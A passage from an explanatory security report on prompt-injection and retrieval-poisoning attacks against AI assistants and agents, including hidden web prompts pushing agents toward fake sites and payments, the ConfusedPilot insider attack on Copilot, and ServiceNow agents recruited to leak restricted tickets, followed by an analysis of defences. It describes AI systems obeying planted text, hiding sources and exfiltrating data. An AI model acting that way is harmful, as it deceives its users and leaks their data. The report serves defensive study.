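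A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat the fake address as the official one. When Zscaler also supplied the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. As with the poisoned document collections, true information on the same subject made the attack less effective.

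Results can be much worse for an application without safeguards. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, reports a Forcepoint laboratory test in which hidden text in an email took control of an unguarded summariser. Forcepoint set up this one program for the test, so the result doesn't show how common such programs are.

### Has anyone lost money?

The payment scam Zscaler reported comes closest to a direct theft, but the report doesn't confirm one. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received payments, but according to SC Media, none matched the small amount the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier scams. Even a matching payment wouldn't have proved that an AI agent sent it, because the site showed the same payment options to human visitors.

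Later accounts can report attempted fraud as if it had caused losses. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the entry on the case in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The OECD marks that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report contains no evidence of such losses. Zscaler may have added to the confusion by writing that its sandbox results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

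The Cline release is the clearest case of harm outside a test, although the harm was an unwanted program on developers' machines. Prompt injection probably played a role, but this is unproven. These sources confirm no victims of EchoLeak, ForcedLeak or the web injections.

Victims might not notice these attacks, or might not recognise them as attacks. EchoLeak kept its email out of Copilot's citations, and ShadowLeak sent data from servers that the victim's employer couldn't monitor. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the scammers may have chosen payments of $1 to $5 to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. A company whose agent paid $3 for a software licence might record the payment as a business expense.

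## How do insider attacks compare with attacks that need no privileges?

The attackers who emailed Copilot users or filled in sales forms had no account at the companies they targeted. An employee has one, and can read many internal documents and usually write to some. This access makes an attack easier but leaves less to gain, because employees don't need to trick an assistant into revealing documents they can open themselves. An insider's gain depends on whose assistant reads the planted text.

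### A false sales report

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested what a dishonest employee could do to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in which Aim Security later found EchoLeak. Copilot drew on documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files within a company. The researchers allowed the attacker only to save a document there and share it with colleagues, not to type into anyone's chat, change anyone else's files or break into any software.

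Their example is an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report that shows rising revenue and recommends expansion. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, writes a rival report with falling revenue and recommends closing the region's sales operation. Bob, the executive who makes the decision, asks Copilot how sales are going.

Eve's first attempt fails because Copilot describes and links to both reports, so Bob can see that one must be wrong. She then adds a sentence claiming that her report overrides all others, and Copilot gives Bob only the false version. The sentence works at the beginning, middle or end of the document. One alternative wording in the study claims that all other information is out of date. CorruptRAG's planted texts use the same claim to displace true passages.

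Two further additions make the attack harder to deal with. When Eve asks for her document to stay anonymous on privacy grounds, Copilot leaves out the link, so Bob can't check who wrote the document. When she labels it confidential, Copilot refuses to answer any questions about jacket sales, although nothing in Alice's report is secret.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that these attacks worked on a commercial product with its protections in place, but they measured how long each attack took to start working and gave no success rates. With one false document among 100 genuine ones on the same subject, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 50 among 500, it took almost seven minutes. In the printed conversations, Eve's report gives northern revenue as $1.1 million, but the reply that supposedly relies on it gives Alice's figure of $11.1 million. Either Copilot mixed up the two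 reports or the researchers made a mistake when writing up the example.

### What remained after deletion

Copilot searches an index, a prepared copy of the documents that the software updates at intervals. A document can therefore influence answers for a short time after its owner deletes it. The researchers deleted material and repeated the same question until the answer changed.

| What they removed | How long Copilot's answers still used it |
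|---|---|
| A false document | 42 seconds |
| False text, leaving the document in place | 74 seconds |
| A genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Genuine text, leaving the document in place | 183 seconds |

If Bob asks during this time, he gets Eve's figures with a link to a page that no longer exists. Eve can't rely on this, because Bob would have to ask within about 42 seconds of the deletion. The false figures last longer if she waits until Bob saves Copilot's answer in his own document. Copilot can then retrieve them from that document, under Bob's name, and Eve can delete her original document.

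The effect on confidentiality is narrower. If a manager shares a secret file by mistake and deletes it before anyone opens it, Copilot might still reveal the contents for up to three minutes. An employee could exploit this without planting anything, but only by asking the right question soon after somebody else's mistake. NVIDIA's red team reported a similar lag. *ConfusedPilot* is therefore better evidence that insiders can corrupt their colleagues' answers than that they can steal their colleagues' documents.

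### Copilot since 2024

Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the work at the DEF CON security conference, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Microsoft now says that it uses classifiers to detect and block indirect injections at several layers, and that Copilot ignores compromised instructions in retrieved material once it detects an attack. These protections are incomplete. EchoLeak's discoverers got past Microsoft's classifiers in 2025, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further Copilot flaws, which Microsoft has since patched.

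Some newer protections apply only to content from outsiders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) discusses a filter that stops hostile messages before they reach a mailbox and a rule that keeps external email out of Copilot. Neither would affect Eve's report, because it is an internal document on a shared drive.

A classifier might now catch the sentence that made Eve's attack work, which claimed that her document replaced earlier versions, but genuine reports say this too. Her false figures contain no instruction for a classifier to detect. It's unclear whether the 2024 attacks still work on the current product, or whether the delay after deletion remains.

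### A ticket that an administrator's agent reads

An insider can also use an injection to get data. ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can recruit one another. In research published in November 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, used a low-privileged account to get information from a ticket the account couldn't open.

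1. The attacker, who can create tickets but can't read other people's, files one with instructions in its description. They tell any agent that reads it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it can't do so itself.
2. An administrator starts an agent that reads and categorises tickets.
3. The software looks for an agent with the necessary tools and finds one that can read and change records.
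4. The second agent copies the restricted text into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opens their own ticket and reads it.

Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started them, even when someone else wrote the text they read. The administrator was allowed to see both tickets, so the permission checks did not stop the agent. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and email the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

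Unlike the EchoLeak and ForcedLeak attackers, Costello's attacker already had an account on the system, so the stolen text could stay inside it. Restrictions on outside web addresses would not have prevented the theft.

ServiceNow told Costello that its software was behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat channel on one team and lets them find each other, but the attack also requires tools that act without asking a person for approval. Costello set up the agents for the test and gave no success rate. His employer also had a commercial interest, since AppOmni (2025) announced a product against such attacks that November. ServiceNow's confirmation makes the mechanism credible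 but doesn't show how many customers are exposed.

The attacker doesn't have to be an employee. In the invented company, 50,000 customers can file support tickets. If an administrator used a similar agent to process the tickets, a customer could try the same attack. If customers can see their own tickets, the attacker could read the result there.

### The gap between two people's rights

In both cases, the attacker benefits from the difference between their own rights and those of the person whose assistant reads the text. Let A(x) be everything that person x can read or do in the company's systems. If attacker a plants text that victim v's assistant obeys, the attacker can gain at most

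G(a, v) = A(v) \ A(a),

which means everything the victim can do and the attacker can't. The actual gain may be smaller, because the assistant may not have all of its user's rights. If the application instead runs on a shared account with more rights than its user, as some of the data agents did, that account's rights replace A(v).

G is nearly empty for the invented company's three handbook editors, because they also administer the system and so can already change its answers and probably read most of its data. For two colleagues in the same team, G might contain little beyond each other's email. It is much larger when a junior employee's text reaches the finance director's assistant. A stranger starts with almost no rights, so G includes nearly everything the victim has, and the stranger has more to gain from that victim than any insider does.

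Insiders with fewer privileges can therefore have a stronger reason to use prompt injection than the most privileged ones. Natanzi and Tang pair their privileged insider with defences such as audit logs and separation of duties (dividing a sensitive task between several people). Those measures suit an administrator, who rarely needs an injection, better than they suit Eve, a saleswoman with access to a shared drive.

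Access rights also don't describe everything Eve gains. She could have emailed Bob her false report, but by planting it she got Copilot to leave out Alice's report, remove Eve's name and present the result as the company's sales data. Bob, unlike Eve, can close the region's sales operation, so A(v) has to include his decisions as well as his files.

David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told The Stack that everything a model can provide should ideally be open to all its users. That would remove differences in what users can read, but the company would have to leave out confidential material. It also wouldn't address Eve's false figures, for which Sancho recommended a closed collection that internal users can't freely add instructions to.

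### Three attackers compared

Suppose the invented company's employee assistant searches the staff wiki and employees' inboxes, and the company offers customers a separate version. The table compares an employee, a customer who can only type questions, and a stranger who can only send email. Most entries are inferred from the cases so far, because few of these differences have been measured directly.

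| | Employee | Customer | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible attackers | 2,000 | 50,000 | Everyone with email |
| Knowledge of documents and likely questions | Reads many of the documents and knows how colleagues ask | Learns from the assistant's answers | Guesses from public information |
| Chance that a colleague's or other user's search retrieves the text | High, because the employee can match the subject and wording | None, unless the application stores what the customer types | Lower for each text, though one long email can cover many subjects |
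| Freedom to retry | Can test on their own assistant, but each page leaves a record | Sees each answer at once, but the company can limit or close the account | Can send many emails, but sees no answers |
| Traceability | The page usually carries the employee's name | The account may have a false name | The address may be disposable |
| Deterrence | May lose their job or face prosecution | May lose the account | Little, especially from another country |
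| Reach | Everyone whose assistant searches the wiki | Usually only the customer | The recipients of the emails |

An employee's best advantage may be the ability to test an attack before a colleague sees it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed their attacks by asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. An employee could do the same from their own account to check whether a planted page works, and adjust it if it doesn't. An outsider could buy the same product and practise on it, but not with the company's documents.

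Knowing the documents seems to help an attacker less than one might expect. In *ConfusedPilot*, the attack worked whether attackers had access to all 500 related documents or only half of them, though the answer took 336 seconds to change in the first case and 587 in the second. *ConfusedPilot* doesn't explain the difference. Knowing which question to target is probably more useful, because most of the poisoning attacks with high success rates required the attacker to anticipate the question.

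The table also shows why traceability doesn't fully protect against insiders. A wiki can record who wrote a page, but that helps only if somebody suspects the page and the assistant still cites it. Eve got Copilot to omit its citation. Even if the company finds her report, she can call it a draft with an honest mistake, whereas an instruction to copy a restricted ticket would be much harder to explain.

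### How much do required privileges lower a severity score?

Security teams often compare flaws by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which ranges from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the system. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3 under version 3.1. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces its ratings, to which FIRST's specification assigns these weights:

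| Property | Microsoft's rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can be) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Determines which formulas apply |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

A changed scope means that the harm extends beyond the systems under the same security authority as the flawed component. The calculation first combines the three kinds of loss:

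ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

It then multiplies the weights for the attack's requirements and adds the two parts:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formulas.

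Now suppose that the same attack required an account. Only the weight for privileges changes:

| Privileges required | Weight | Exploitability | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a stranger) | 0.85 | 3.887 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Low (an ordinary employee) | 0.68 | 3.110 | 8.5 | High |
| High (an administrator) | 0.50 | 2.286 | 7.6 | High |

The attack vector is still rated "network", because FIRST applies that rating even when an attacker has to be on the company's internal network. EchoLeak therefore scores only 0.8 points lower when the attacker is an ordinary employee than when the attacker is a stranger. The reduction is the same regardless of how many people have suitable accounts.

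This comparison assumes that both attackers cause the same loss. Under FIRST's rules, an analyst counts only the access that an attack adds, which is close to the gap between A(v) and A(a). If an employee could already read most of what the victim's assistant reveals, the analyst might lower the confidentiality loss from high to low, and the score would fall to 6.4 (medium severity). If the employee attacks the finance director, the loss could stay high, which would keep the score at 8.5.

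Other rating choices can change the score by more than 0.8. Microsoft rated user interaction as "none", but EchoLeak worked only after the victim asked Copilot a question. FIRST's definition covers any case where another user must take part, so "required" seems at least as defensible. That rating would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.2. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a second assessment of the same flaw, with unchanged scope and no loss of integrity, which gives 7.5. The two published scores differ by 1.8 points, slightly more than the 1.7-point difference between an attacker with no privileges and an administrator when Microsoft's other ratings stay the same.

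A CVSS score also measures only the severity of a vulnerability, not how likely an attack is, and FIRST (2019) warns in its user guide against using it alone to assess risk. For example, EchoLeak's severity score was 9.3, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in June 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). OpenCVE also lists an EPSS score, which estimates the probability of exploitation. It rose from below 0.4 per cent in July 2025 to 11.3 per cent later, while the severity score didn't change. Neither score measures how likely one of the invented company's own employees is to plant a document.

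### The case for putting strangers first

Strangers are far more numerous than employees, and they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an employee's planted page has a 50 per cent chance of working and a stranger's email has a 1 per cent chance. After 69 emails, the stranger has about the same chance of at least one success as the employee has with one page. If each email had only a one in a thousand chance, sending one to each of the company's 2,000 employees would still give the stranger an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. These success rates are invented, but they show how a large number of attempts can compensate for a low success rate.

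Strangers also face less risk when they fail, because they can discard one address and use another, while an employee who plants a hostile page may lose a career. The evidence of actual attempts also points to strangers. Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of injections on public web pages, though many were pranks or attempts to protect a site, and the unauthorised Cline release probably began with a stranger's bug report.

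The calculation is too favourable to strangers in one respect, because their attempts aren't independent. If a mail filter blocks the first email, it will probably block the next 1,999 copies. The attacker can vary the wording, but repetition is most useful to someone who can see the results, and a stranger who only sends email usually can't tell whether a failed email was blocked, ignored or never retrieved.

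### The case for putting insiders first

People and software are more likely to trust text planted by an insider than text planted by an outsider. A company has reason to be suspicious of an email from an unknown address, but its assistant is meant to find wiki pages written by colleagues. A mail filter or firewall doesn't inspect a page that an employee writes from inside the network. Sancho called a document collection that any internal user can change "a significant security flaw".

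A single wiki page can also affect everyone who searches the wiki, and its author can choose a subject that matters to a particular executive. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that vendors of these systems concentrate on outside attacks and neglect insiders. The two newer email measures for Copilot are consistent with this claim, although Microsoft's classifiers also cover internal documents in principle.

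Counting employees may also underestimate the number of people who can attack in this way. An outsider who steals an employee's password gets that person's write access and can ask the assistant the same questions. Any page the outsider plants carries the employee's name, so tracing it leads to the victim of the theft, and the threat of dismissal does not deter the outsider. Planning for a dishonest employee therefore also helps a security team prepare for a stolen account.

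However, most insiders have simpler ways to cause harm. An employee who wants to mislead colleagues can edit the wiki they read, and one who wants to steal files can often start with those they can already open. Prompt injection helps them only when the target is beyond their own permissions, as in Costello's test, or when the assistant makes the attack harder to notice, as with Eve's missing citation.

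### What the two sides disagree about

Those who prioritise attacks by strangers expect many attempts, while those who prioritise insider attacks expect each attempt to succeed more often and do more damage. The number of insider attempts is the hardest of these to establish. *ConfusedPilot* and the ServiceNow case are both demonstrations by researchers, not documented cases of an employee attacking an employer's assistant.

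Public reports would also make strangers look like the main problem, because anyone can search the open web for planted instructions, while only a company can search its own wiki. An employer that finds a hostile page may mistake it for an error, or fire the employee who wrote it without publishing anything. Vulnerability databases may also miss some insider attacks, since a vendor has less reason to register a flaw if it considers the behaviour intended.

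Which attackers to defend against first depends partly on what the application reads. While the invented company's assistant searches only the handbook, insiders come first, along with anyone who has taken over their accounts. Once the assistant searches inboxes, strangers should come first, because they can reach every employee, including the finance director, and have the most to gain and the least to lose. Insiders should still come first only if they are much more likely to attack or much more successful, and nothing in these cases shows that they are.

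That ranking would change for an agent that reads only internal tickets on behalf of administrators. Strangers may have no access to the ticket system, while any employee who can file a ticket can write text that an agent with an administrator's rights will read. The company would learn more about its exposure by looking for places where people can write to an agent that has more rights than they do than by asking whether its employees are trustworthy.

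## Which defences control what reaches the model?

A company can often control whose text its assistant reads. It can restrict who writes to a source, leave a source out of some searches, or remove suspicious passages before they enter the prompt. These controls help even if the model would obey every hostile instruction it received, but most of them also take away something users want.

Suppose the invented company's assistant searches the handbook, the staff wiki, support tickets and inboxes. These are the company's main options:

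| Control | Writers it stops | Writers it misses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only named people can edit a source | Everyone else | The named editors and anyone using their accounts | Colleagues can't add or correct pages |
| A second person approves each change | A lone editor whose change looks wrong | An editor whose false text is plausible | New information arrives late |
| Sensitive questions go only to an approved collection | Wiki authors, customers and strangers | The collection's editors | Useful material kept elsewhere |
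| Search covers only documents by the organisation's members | Customers and strangers | Employees, and outsiders whose text an employee has copied | Contracts, tickets and letters from outside |
| Search covers only the user's own documents | Colleagues and strangers who share files | Anyone whose text the user has saved | Colleagues' work |
| External email is a separate source | Strangers, while the user searches internal documents | Strangers, when the user searches external email | Answers that combine the two |

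### Permissions and review

The company could let only 20 people edit the wiki, which would remove most of its 2,000 reachable writers but also most of the reason for having a wiki. It could instead leave the wiki open and let the assistant search only pages that a reviewer has approved. Each approval has to cover a single version of a page, or an author could get a harmless page approved and then add hostile text.

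The reviewer also needs to see the text as the model will receive it, because a displayed web page doesn't show instructions hidden in its code, like those Greshake and colleagues used. A false number is harder to catch than an instruction, because the reviewer has to know the right number or look it up.

Human review suits a handbook that changes a few times a year, but not an inbox. If somebody has to read every email before the assistant can summarise it, the assistant saves no work.

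### Smaller collections and narrower searches

For applications that must keep an open source, NVIDIA suggests several ways to narrow what each search covers. One is to set up tightly controlled collections for particular subjects, such as HR. The invented company's software could search only the handbook for every question about leave, so false wiki pages about parental leave would not affect the answer. But if an employee asks how long they can stay at home after their son is born, the software might not recognise this as an HR question, and it would then search everything.

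Another suggestion is to let users choose whether to search their own documents, documents from people in their organisation, or all documents. Either of the narrower choices should exclude the malicious Google document that Harang's attacker shared with a victim. Neither would have helped Bob, the executive in *ConfusedPilot*, because searching the organisation's documents would still find Eve's false sales report, and searching only his own would exclude Alice's true report as well as Eve's.

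NVIDIA also suggests excluding external email or treating it as a separate source, so that it doesn't mix with other results. With separate sources, a question about leave would not have put the EchoLeak email in the same prompt as private files. A request to summarise the day's external email would still retrieve the EchoLeak email, but the prompt would contain mostly other outside messages, so the attacker would have less to steal.

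Because of the separation, an employee who wants to know whether a supplier's latest email matches the signed contract would have to search twice and compare the results. If both searches take place in one conversation, the software may include the first results in the prompt for the second, which would mix the two sources anyway.

### Labels that record who wrote a text

Limiting a search to the organisation's own documents works only if the software knows who wrote each one. It therefore needs a provenance label, which the ingestion software has to create when it copies a text into the corpus. A useful label would record:

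- the system the text came from, and the document's identifier and version there
- the account that wrote the text, and whether it belonged to an employee, a customer or someone unknown
- how the text got into that system, including the original source if software copied it
- when it arrived, and who approved it, if anyone did

Each passage has to keep its author label after the software splits up the document. A page can also have several authors. If the software records only the last editor, it will label a customer's paragraph with an employee's name as soon as that employee corrects a spelling mistake in it.

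Copying text between systems can lose the same information. When software turns a support email into a Jira ticket, Jira may record that software as the author instead of the email's sender. Summarising is worse, because one sentence may draw on several texts and whoever saves the summary may appear as its author. Bob, for example, would appear as the author of a summary containing Eve's false figures if he saved it.

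A cautious rule would give a summary the lowest trust level of anything the model read while writing it:

trust(summary) = min(trust(s₁), trust(s₂), …, trust(sₙ)).

This applies Lynch and Harang's principle that tainted material stays untrusted. However, a summary of 50 internal reports and one customer's email would count as customer text. If employees often saved such summaries, much of the wiki could get the lowest label until somebody reviewed it. The label is also lost when a person retypes the text.

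Researchers have done little work on this stage. Of the four defences that Xu and colleagues found there, two act only after a bad answer, by tracing it to the passage that caused it. The other two are D-RAG, which decentralises provenance and access control, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. A cryptographic record can show that a text hasn't changed since somebody signed it, but not that the text was true.

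### What an authorised editor can still do

Permissions, approved collections and provenance labels all rely on accounts to distinguish people. A stranger without a suitable account fails these checks, but a dishonest handbook editor, or a thief with the editor's password, passes all of them. Once somebody suspects a problem, the labels can help the company find other changes made from the same account.

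*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system, RAGShield, that addresses insiders with valid credentials who change a number in a genuine document, for example a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embedding model gives the two versions nearly identical vectors, with a similarity above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. A filter that compares these vectors can therefore detect almost no difference.

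RAGShield instead extracts the numbers from a document and compares them with a registry built from several sources. It also checks whether any change came at a time when such figures normally change. The invented company could compare the leave entitlement in its handbook with the one in its payroll system. This comparison works only for facts that somebody has recorded independently. For other changes, the company could require approval from a second editor. An attacker would then have to deceive that editor or steal another account.

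### Filters for retrieved passages

When a company can't restrict the writers, it can still examine the passages that a search returns. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a filter called FilterRAG against PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts pack a question and a false answer into a few dozen words. A small language model first answers the user's question from each retrieved passage separately. The software then looks in the passage for words similar to those in the question or that answer, and calculates

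density = occurrences of matching words ÷ number of different words in the passage.

Suppose a planted passage has 25 different words and the matching words occur 15 times, giving it a density of 0.6. A genuine passage with 100 different words and 20 occurrences has a density of 0.2. A threshold of 0.4 would remove the planted passage and keep the genuine one. A high threshold lets planted texts through and a low one discards genuine texts, so Edemacu and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained classifier to combine the density with three other measures. They report performance close to that of the original RAG systems.

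The invented company's handbook might list frequently asked questions, each with a one-line answer. Those entries look much like PoisonedRAG's texts, so the filter could remove the best source available. An attacker could also lower the density by adding other words, and a longer document like ToxicRAG's would have a lower density anyway. Mohanty and colleagues point out that nobody evaluated FilterRAG against an attacker who adapts to the property it measures.

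According to Xu and colleagues, many filters assume that planted text looks abnormal, while newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the corpus. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which proposes two defences inside the search component, concedes that both may fail if the hostile document is a good match for the question. Xu and colleagues also found that researchers had tested few defences against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

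One filter did better in such a test. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, which groups similar passages to find and isolate planted ones. When attackers who knew about it replaced words with synonyms, they succeeded 12 per cent of the time. This is a fairly mild test, because synonyms leave the false claim and most of the passage's meaning intact. Grouping may also work less well when the attacker plants only one passage.

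### Three layers and a change of formatting

TriShieldRAG combines several of these ideas, on the theory that a planted text would have to get past every layer:

1. The ingest guard gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on repetitive wording and on signs such as the exact wording of the target question. It blocks documents that score 0.5 or more.
2. The retrieval scorer gives each remaining passage a trust score, which is 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency with the other retrieved passages + 0.20 × relevance to the question. It drops passages below 0.35.
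3. In the consensus stage, three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the passages that are left. If no two agree, the software drops the least trusted third of the passages and asks once more.

Mohanty and colleagues tested the system with the planted texts from PoisonedRAG, five for each of the 100 questions in each question set. They then adapted the attack by leaving the question off the front of each text and giving the document an ordinary title. These changes required no new false text and no access to the search component. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages.

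| Question set | Attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79 | 1 |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56 | 62 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86 | 85 |

The ingest guard had provided nearly all the protection against the original attack by detecting a single sign, the presence of the question in the planted text. Every planted text contained the question and therefore scored exactly 0.5. When the question was left out, all 500 texts for each set passed the guard. The defence then did more harm than good on Natural Questions and made no measurable difference on HotpotQA.

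The retrieval scorer failed because planted texts on the same question resemble each other. Once enough of them are retrieved, they look more consistent than the genuine passages. On Natural Questions this happened when about 21 per cent of the retrieved passages were planted, compared with 25 per cent on HotpotQA and 56 per cent on MS-MARCO.

The provenance score did not prevent this, even though the researchers had labelled the planted documents as poisoned, an advantage they now call unrealistic. Such a label lowers a passage's provenance to 0.1. But if the passage has full marks for consistency and relevance, its trust score is still

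0.45 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.595,

well above the cut-off of 0.35. A strict rule excluding everything with that label would have stopped the passage. A company that has reliable labels should therefore use them to decide what the search covers, instead of letting other qualities make up for a bad source.

The consensus stage had a different weakness, which is the "blind spot" in the paper's full title. All three models read the same passages, so the same false evidence can mislead all of them. When the attacker had planted all five passages, the models' average agreement was 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker's answer won 99 per cent of the time. On several questions Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out a contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

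With just one planted passage among five, the system gave the attacker's answer 13 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when nothing was planted. Even without an attack, the second round of questions discarded a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently. The researchers partly blame the second round for the poor results under the adapted attack, but by their own counts it discarded no genuine passages when three or more of the five were planted. With a second round, the system also needs six model calls for each question instead of one.

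### Counting answers from separate passages

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that reading each passage in isolation increases independence more than using models from different companies does. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had introduced RobustRAG, a defence based on this principle. In its basic form, RobustRAG gives the model the question with one passage at a time, and the model may reply that it doesn't know. The software then combines the replies. A hostile passage can corrupt only the reply based on it.

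Suppose the company's search returns ten passages about parental leave. Eight lead the model to the right answer, one leads it to the attacker's answer, and one says nothing useful, so the model abstains. The attacker now replaces some of the passages that gave the right answer:

| Votes altered | Right answer | Attacker's answer | Abstentions | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | Right answer |
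| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Right answer |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Attacker's answer |

Each altered vote takes one from the right answer and adds one to the attacker's. If the right answer starts with a votes and the attacker's with b, the right answer survives c altered votes when

a − c > b + c, or c < (a − b) ÷ 2.

Here (8 − 1) ÷ 2 is 3.5, so the right answer survives three altered votes but not four.

This guarantee holds whatever the hostile passages contain, because each passage gets only one vote. It therefore covers attackers who know exactly how the defence works, as long as they control few enough passages. Xiang and colleagues tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, using ten passages from Google Search, one of them hostile. They could guarantee a correct answer to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but only 26 to 38 per cent of questions with short free-text answers. In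 trials of actual attacks, the success rate against the defended system was never above 15 per cent, while some attacks on the undefended system succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

Free text is harder to put to a vote because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the replies, keeps the frequent ones, and asks the model to answer from those alone. With the default settings and nine replies that aren't abstentions, a keyword must appear in at least two replies to be kept. The attacker's keyword is dropped if the replies split 8 to 1, but if they split 5 to 4, both keywords stay and the model has to choose between them. Treating the method as a simple vote therefore overstates the protection for free text.

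RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. It kept most of its accuracy on short questions when there was no attack, but on one model the keyword version lowered the score for written biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100. Reading passages separately also makes it harder to combine them. An employee who asks whether part-time staff get full parental leave may need one passage on leave and another on part-time contracts. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work.

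*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce this loss. It also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then uses another model to find contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the whole group to the language model. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are hostile and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes.

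The two teams disagree about whether a passage's rank is evidence of its reliability. Shen and colleagues use rank because web search engines have spent more than two decades resisting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on it because attackers can influence it. Shen and colleagues' argument is reasonable for Google Search, but the invented company's assistant ranks passages only by closeness to the question. A planted text that begins with the question could rank first, and a preference for higher ranks would then favour the attacker.

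### When only one document holds the answer

The example's assumption of eight correct votes is optimistic for a company's internal documents. If only the handbook states the number of weeks, the search might return one passage with the right answer and nine with nothing useful, so the right answer wins by one vote to none. An attacker who plants one passage ties the vote, and one who plants two wins it, because the handbook gets only one vote however accurate it is.

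Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the problem is solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber hostile ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone. In their tests, the guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were hostile. *PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes a newer way to combine passages that works even when hostile and genuine ones have very similar embeddings, but it also relies on most passages being genuine.

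This limit may help explain why RobustRAG did worse in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where planted passages usually outnumbered correct ones.

Counting passages can also give one author several votes. If the software split a long email like EchoLeak's into many passages, each could count as a vote. Mohanty and colleagues suggest a quota requiring retrieved passages to come from different sources. The quota would need reliable provenance labels, and a stranger could still send emails from several addresses.

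Voting therefore works best for questions that many independent sources answer, such as those about well-known public facts. For parental leave, the company already knows that the handbook is the authoritative source. If the assistant searches only the handbook for that question, false wiki pages and emails get no votes, though the handbook's three editors could still change the answer.

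## Which defences still hold after the model has read hostile text?

The invented company's assistant can answer a question about parental leave from the handbook alone, but it has to read what strangers have written to summarise the morning's email. Once hostile text is in the prompt, two kinds of defence remain. Training and detectors make the model less likely to follow instructions in the text, and controls outside the model limit what it can do if it follows them.

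### Training a model to rank its sources

The instruction hierarchy is OpenAI's method for training models to respect the ranking of roles. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, combined the rankings in several vendors' documents:

| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's own safety rules |
| Full | The platform's system prompt |
| High | The application developer's prompt and most tool descriptions |
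| Medium | The user's message |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's earlier replies |
| None | Retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, uploaded files, automatically saved memory, and text that the user quotes |

The company's handbook and a stranger's email both rank at the bottom because the assistant retrieves both. This ranking is right for instructions, since the assistant shouldn't follow any from either source. But it gives no basis for trusting the handbook over the email when they disagree about the number of weeks.

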